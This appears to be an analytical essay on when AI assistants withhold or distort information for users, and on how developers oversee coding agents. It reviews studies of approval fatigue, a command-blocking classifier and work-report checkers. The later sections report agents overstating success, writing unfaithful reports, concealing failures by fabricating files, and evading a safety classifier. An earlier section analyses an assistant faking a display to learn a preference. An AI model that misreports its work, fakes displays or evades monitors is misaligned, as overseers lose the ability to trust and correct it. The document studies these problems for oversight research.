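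This works only if the user can't tell which three positions the glance left open, because otherwise they could infer that the hand is at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether people can be unable to tell what their own evidence rules out. In the assistance games below, users know what they have observed, so the assistant has other reasons for hiding information.

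### Hiding the options that won't work

A user wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, and asks the computer which of CUDA's ten versions are available. Some of the available versions are incompatible with other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones, but the user doesn't. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list the user sees. The reward is 1 if the user installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

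The best policy is to hide every incompatible version. If five versions are available and two work, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. With the filtered list, they always succeed, even if they don't know that the assistant has changed anything.

Good's theorem still holds, because the filtered list contains information that the full list lacks. Emmons and colleagues distinguish between interference by a single action and interference by a whole policy. Removing a version counts as interference by a single action, since anyone with the full list could cross out an item. It doesn't count as interference by the whole policy, because a user who knows the assistant's rule learns from the filtered list which versions work, and nobody could work that out from the full list. The filtered list leaves out the incompatible versions that are available, so neither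 list is more informative than the other.

Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. If the assistant interferes in an optimal pair, they replace its policy with a more informative one that has the same effects. The user can reproduce the old observations from the new ones and act as before, so the reward doesn't fall. Because these replacements might never end, the proof uses the optimal policy that leaves the user with the least entropy about the state. Under other optimal policies, the assistant may still hide information, such as facts that don't affect the reward.

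If an assistant knows nothing the user doesn't, it has no need to interfere even with single actions. In another example, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where someone has turned off error messages. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without messages, the user should not run the experiment, because it would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant turns the messages back on, the user can run it only after a successful installation and earn 0.5 on average. The assistant's best policy is therefore to turn them on, even though they reveal its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training an AI on human ratings of its work, which earlier research found can reward the AI for hiding error messages.

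### What a message would change

If the assistant could tell the user which versions work, it could leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can send the user everything it knows without taking time or effort, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. They add that real messages do take time and effort, and that people may misunderstand them.

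Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example that shows how much a message can be worth. A user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it earns zero:

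| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission but can't say which code it has, the user should agree only if the version is 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. If the assistant could send one bit naming the type of code, the user would approve only matching code and earn 2, so it would be best to leave every decision to the user.

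The effect of adding a channel too narrow to carry everything the assistant knows is less predictable. Garber and colleagues prove that it never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can mean that the assistant asks permission less often under the best policy.

### Faking a choice to learn what the user wants

The second reason for interference is that the assistant needs to learn something from the user. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user picks one of two computers in a shared cluster, and the assistant later has to choose a computer on the user's behalf. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made the ordinary processor. Both available computers are built for ordinary processors, so the user's choice would reveal only the minor preference. The assistant can learn the stronger preference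 by making one computer look like a graphics machine and seeing which the user picks.

The first choice is worth at most 1 and the later one is worth 10. If the assistant has to guess between two equally likely preferences, the later choice earns 5 on average. The trick raises this to 10 and loses at most 1 on the first choice. Unlike the filtered CUDA list, the trick is interference at both levels.

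Some optimal pairs of strategies avoid withholding information, but they need a prearranged code, such as the user picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics machines". A user who picks the machine they like better wouldn't follow such a code. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the user has the missing information. If both players can send messages freely, the assistant no longer needs to withhold information.

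This is a false display, like the gauge that exaggerated the tilt. The user believes they picked a graphics machine and may plan their work around it. Emmons and colleagues defend the example by noting that an assistant with many decisions can't keep asking, but here it would need to ask only one question: "If a graphics machine were free, would you take it?" The user would answer much as they would make the fake choice, and the assistant could remember the answer.

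### Hiding details to prevent mistakes

Even if neither the assistant nor the user has private information, the assistant may have reason to hide things from a user who makes mistakes. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives both values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. After reading the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average.

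Emmons and colleagues assume that the user is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With two options, the probability of picking the better one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

where β measures how reliable the user is. At β = 1, someone with the manual picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and almost never when it is 7. Someone with the summary treats every case as a difference of 4 and is wrong 1.8% of the time. The summary earns 3.93 on average and the manual 3.86.

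The gain is small, and it depends on the user:

| β | Summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In this model, the least reliable users do better with the manual. Learning that 7 points are at stake improves their choices more than learning that only 1 is at stake worsens them. Emmons and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently unreliable user, extra information about a single decision never lowers the expected reward. For a sufficiently reliable user, hiding details helps only if they concern how much better the best option is. Hiding which option is best would do harm.

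Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as longer and easier to misread, but their formula includes neither length nor difficulty, so under it a one-line message, "the first setting is better by 1", would lead to just as many mistakes. The example therefore shows that people may take less care when less is at stake, which is a different problem from overload. They didn't test whether people make mistakes this way.

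### How much to hide

When an assistant hides options to tell a user one thing, the user loses information about another. To measure this, Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user sees only the first score. The assistant sees the second score of some or all of the products, and can only hide products. Its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second scores, counting any score it can't see as 0.5.

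When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for them. When the user was more reliable, the assistant had to leave enough products visible for the user's own information to influence the choice. An assistant that didn't know any of the second scores did best by hiding nothing.

The tradeoff is easy to calculate for a user who always picks the highest first score on display:

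| Products hidden | Value if the assistant knows no second scores | Value if it knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could show the second scores, the user would pick the best product every time and get 1.48 on average. Hiding products achieves a little over half of that improvement.

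### Leaving things out and concealing them

A guide that can name only one object at a time isn't concealing the others when it leaves them out. An assistant that has room for a fact and still omits it is harder to judge. Under the formal definition, an assistant that hides a reading from a flight controller because it would take too long to read isn't interfering, since the delay changes the reward. But a designer could justify withholding almost anything by setting a high enough penalty for speaking.

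In other cases the definition is too strict. Emmons and colleagues concede that it can count an assistant as interfering for merely declining to repeat something the user knows. At the policy level, an assistant that knows a door is locked counts as interfering if it could visibly try the handle and doesn't.

A more practical test is whether the user could get the fact by asking. The Shuttle controllers could open any display by hand, so a reading missing from the screen was omitted but not concealed. The CUDA user cannot bring back the full list, so the assistant conceals the other versions. This matters if the user was willing to replace the incompatible software to get a newer version, which the game's reward does not account for. An assistant that shows the summary first and keeps the manual one click away can preserve most of the summary's benefit without concealing anything.

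*Attention Management*, an economics paper by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), models an adviser who cares about the quality of the user's decision but not about the effort of reading. If the decision depends on a single issue, the adviser always does best to make everything available. If it depends on several, the adviser may do better to withhold some information so that the user pays attention to the rest. The same economists' *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) gives an example with three possible states, in which the adviser should distort the information when reading takes moderate effort.

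Withholding information doesn't help a user who weighs the effort of reading against its benefit, because they could have skipped whatever wasn't worth reading. The assistant is overruling them about how much effort to put into the decision, which is hard to justify unless someone else bears the consequences, as a patient does when the user is a doctor.

Well-meant withholding can also fail because people don't understand the reasoning behind it. In *For the 'Greater Good'*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) divided 2,600 people into groups of four who had to share out two options. Some participants saw their exact payoffs, while others received only a recommendation, which a computer had chosen to maximise the group's total. When individual and group interests were aligned, the recommendations should in theory have produced the best possible total, but they did no better than full information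 because too few people followed them. Across all situations, people followed about 71.5% of the recommendations. When interests conflicted, 38% of participants followed recommendations that were bad for them personally, mostly because they had misunderstood the game. People had more reason to distrust these recommendations, which served the group, than they would have to distrust an assistant that served only them.

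### Knowing that something is missing

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because the user's beliefs can still be *calibrated*, meaning that 70% of the things they consider 70% likely are true. Interference makes the user less certain, but it does not bias them if they know the assistant's policy. If the policy changes between rounds, they also need to know how it changes. A user who is unsure of the policy can instead assign a probability to each possible one, provided those probabilities are themselves calibrated.

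For example, suppose one fuel tank in ten has a fault, and the assistant reports only serious faults, which are 80% of the total. It says nothing about a particular tank. A user who knows the rule concludes that the probability of a fault is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

A user who thinks the assistant reports every fault will be certain that any tank it doesn't mention has no fault. They will be wrong about one in 46 of those tanks.

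Most people seem to be closer to the second user. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging and three against, while others read only one side. The one-sided readers considered their information just as adequate as those who read both sides did, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 out of 100). About 88% of those who had read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who had read both sides and 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. When the researchers showed some of the one-sided readers the missing arguments, about two thirds kept their original recommendation, but as a group they now favoured merging about as often as people who had read both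 sides from the start.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game in which one player could withhold unfavourable information from another. Many people were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites evidence that people also make fewer such errors when someone alerts them to what may be missing.

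Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they interfere and let the user override it. For the CUDA list, one line would be enough: "Showing 2 of 5 versions; 3 hidden as incompatible", with a button to show them all. The user would then know the rule and could interpret the list correctly. A drone operator may not have the few seconds it takes to read such a line, but an assistant can explain a fixed rule once, before the task begins.

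The user still has to trust that the stated rule is the real one. They could check by opening some of the hidden items at random. If they needed one in ten of the hidden items, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those, but the chance falls to about 3% if they needed only one in a thousand.

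## Supervising AI agents

Developers who supervise software agents can usually look up whatever a summary leaves out, but there is far too much to read. A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. It drafts a plan, writes out its reasoning, reads files, edits code and makes *tool calls*, such as running a command or searching the web. Sometimes it stops to ask for permission. When it finishes, it reports what it did, often in the description of a *pull request*, which is a proposal to add its changes to the shared code.

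The user of an AI agent sees a selection of what it does. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool for agents that use a web browser, shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). The coding agent Claude Code long required the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

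### What developers check and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work.

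Developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and cut large tasks into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, though an unusually long run made some of them suspicious. Afterwards they ran tests and read the *diff*, which marks the lines of code that have changed. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked, while others hardly looked at the code for prototypes.

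Four shortcuts made the final review manageable:

- reading the agent's plan and assuming that the agent had followed it
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming function names, change summaries and the agent's stated reasons for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the programming language or library was unfamiliar.

The last is the most worrying, because the developer trusts the agent most where they are least able to catch a mistake. One developer had released a feature written in a language they hadn't known a month earlier.

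They also lacked useful information. Some didn't know what happened to the customer data they sent to the agent. When an agent fixed one mistake, they couldn't be sure what else it had changed, so they had to review everything again. The agent's explanations were also unreliable. One developer estimated that they were wrong about 10% of the time, and that the wrong ones were stated just as confidently as the right ones.

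Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, while only 20% logged or audited its actions. 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents write. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, which made watching less necessary.

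### Approval requests

Reviewing the finished code is not enough, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace there. In the survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew about security incidents weren't more careful either. Those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without looking closely, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

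In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are harmless. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue. A separate program that classifies commands blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

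The testers knew they were in a study and had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also announcing the classifier as the new default, and it does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test. That number matters because a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

An assistant that asks for approval too often could ask only about doubtful actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For a second, a language model chose which actions to ask about. A third set rules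 in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action.

| | Every action | Model chooses | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model's selection included all seven unrequested actions, the best possible result on the main point. These actions made up 70% of its requests, compared with 39% for the group that saw everything. But people approved 46% of them, slightly more than the 40% in the group that saw everything. The rules did worst, largely because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

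Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they might well have welcomed the call. Excluding that action, approval was 32% in the first group and 40% in the second. The session was also too short to cause much fatigue, so it is weak evidence on whether fewer requests help over a working day. Every group read the same neutral description of each action, which left out that the person had not asked for it. That may have been the most useful fact to include, but Yan didn't test a request that included it.

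### Displays built around the agent's steps

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the interfaces of current agents are poorly matched to what supervisors need to know. They show the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and request permission whenever the agent needs it to continue. The supervisor needs to judge other things, such as whether the result serves their goal and what a step could damage. These judgments take slow, deliberate thought, but a stream of routine requests encourages quick, habitual responses. The paper adds that long use of agents can erode the skills a supervisor needs.

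*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study based on interviews and a survey, gives some support for this view. The software practitioners in the study wanted to know whether an action matched their intention, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to the supervisor's job. The software could:

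- have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- ask, before a consequential approval, what assumption it rests on
- collect related actions into one batch and show their combined effect as a diff
- leave to automatic checks whatever needs no human judgement
- plant known errors to measure whether the supervisor still notices them
- compare the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.

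Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could add breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise without AI, and give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. Their paper is a position paper and doesn't test these proposals. The dangerous command that Anthropic planted was an error of the kind they describe, and it shows how informative one can be. They acknowledge the risk that routine use of planted errors would also let employers monitor their staff.

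Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display organised around the user's questions. In their first study, 12 people used the standard Magentic-UI. One task was to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price after failing to find it, and only three of those six users noticed.

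The researchers then tried three summaries on 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but took longer with the list. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

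For the final study, the researchers added the list to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four results with this display and four with the standard one.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

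The new display helped people find errors faster. They made only two more correct judgements with it, which is too few to be evidence that it helped them find more errors. It also made them more confident when they were wrong. The green ticks beside completed requirements may partly explain this. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so users saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

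### Checks that cannot reveal the error

People can also be confident for the wrong reasons when they do their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the rest it had a silent defect that the checks missed. People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

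For someone who knew these proportions, a passed check would raise the probability that the agent's first version was correct from one third to one half. The check rules out only the visible defects, so repeating it adds no information. In one task, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

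Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases included a targeted check whose results could expose the defect. Participants misread those results in five cases, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the other 26, plus two defects that they found in other ways, which gives the total of 28. The largest loss was in cases where participants did extra checking but got no results that could expose the defect. An assistant could help with this by listing the requirements that no test had covered, such as "refunds: not tested". Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this but did not try it.

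Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

### When the agent reports on its own work

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. The agent under review was then also choosing which facts to report, a difficulty that the guide for the visually impaired user did not have.

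*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and wrote that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code was discarding every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

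Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports that AI agents wrote about their work with the records of that work and found that 162, or 37%, contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, 69% overstated success. Users had to send an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out each problem.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a much lower rate, with only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests having descriptions that badly mismatched the code. Their automatic score relied on crude signs, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed, and it caught just 55% of the bad mismatches that human labelers identified. It also could not detect a false claim that the new code works. They classified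 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the description included changes that the agent had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes. Omissions are harder for a reader to catch because nothing in the description points to them.

Assistive state estimation would not correct these errors, because it measures the user's error against the assistant's belief. Suppose the agent puts the probability that its repair works at 0.9, while a careful reader of its records would put it at 0.2. The user starts at 0.5, and a confident report moves them to 0.9. The user's error falls to zero when measured against the agent's belief, but rises from 0.28 bits to 1.97 bits when measured against the careful reader's. The assistant with two fuel gauges could have foreseen that showing only the alarm would mislead the operator, but this agent can't foresee that its report will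 mislead the user, because its own belief is wrong.

An agent may also have learned to write reports that win approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

### A summary from a separate system

A second system can review an agent's work without having to defend it, but the review helps only if it uses evidence other than the agent's report. A reviewer that reads only that report has the same information as the user. Likewise, green ticks on a checklist that repeats the agent's account don't independently confirm that the work is correct.

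Yang and colleagues built a separate checker, FaithDetector, which picks out the checkable claims in the agent's report, compares them with the record of what the agent did beforehand and returns the relevant excerpts. It scored 93% on a measure that averages its performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same language model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same records but only a general request to find unfaithful claims. Knowing what kinds of misstatement to look for therefore made a large difference. The score measures agreement with human annotators, so it doesn't show whether developers would catch more errors with the checker's help.

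Anthropic's classifier is similarly separate, since it judges each command before the agent can run it. It blocked all but six of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers refused, as well as 800 that they approved. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier objected to would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone. But even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

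None of these experiments tested whether a group given a separate system's summary catches more errors than a group given the agent's own. Such a test should also record how confident people are, because a tick from an independent checker could be as falsely reassuring as one from the agent. For the database repair, a more useful message would show the claim that the tables would exist next to the line of code that discarded the instructions.
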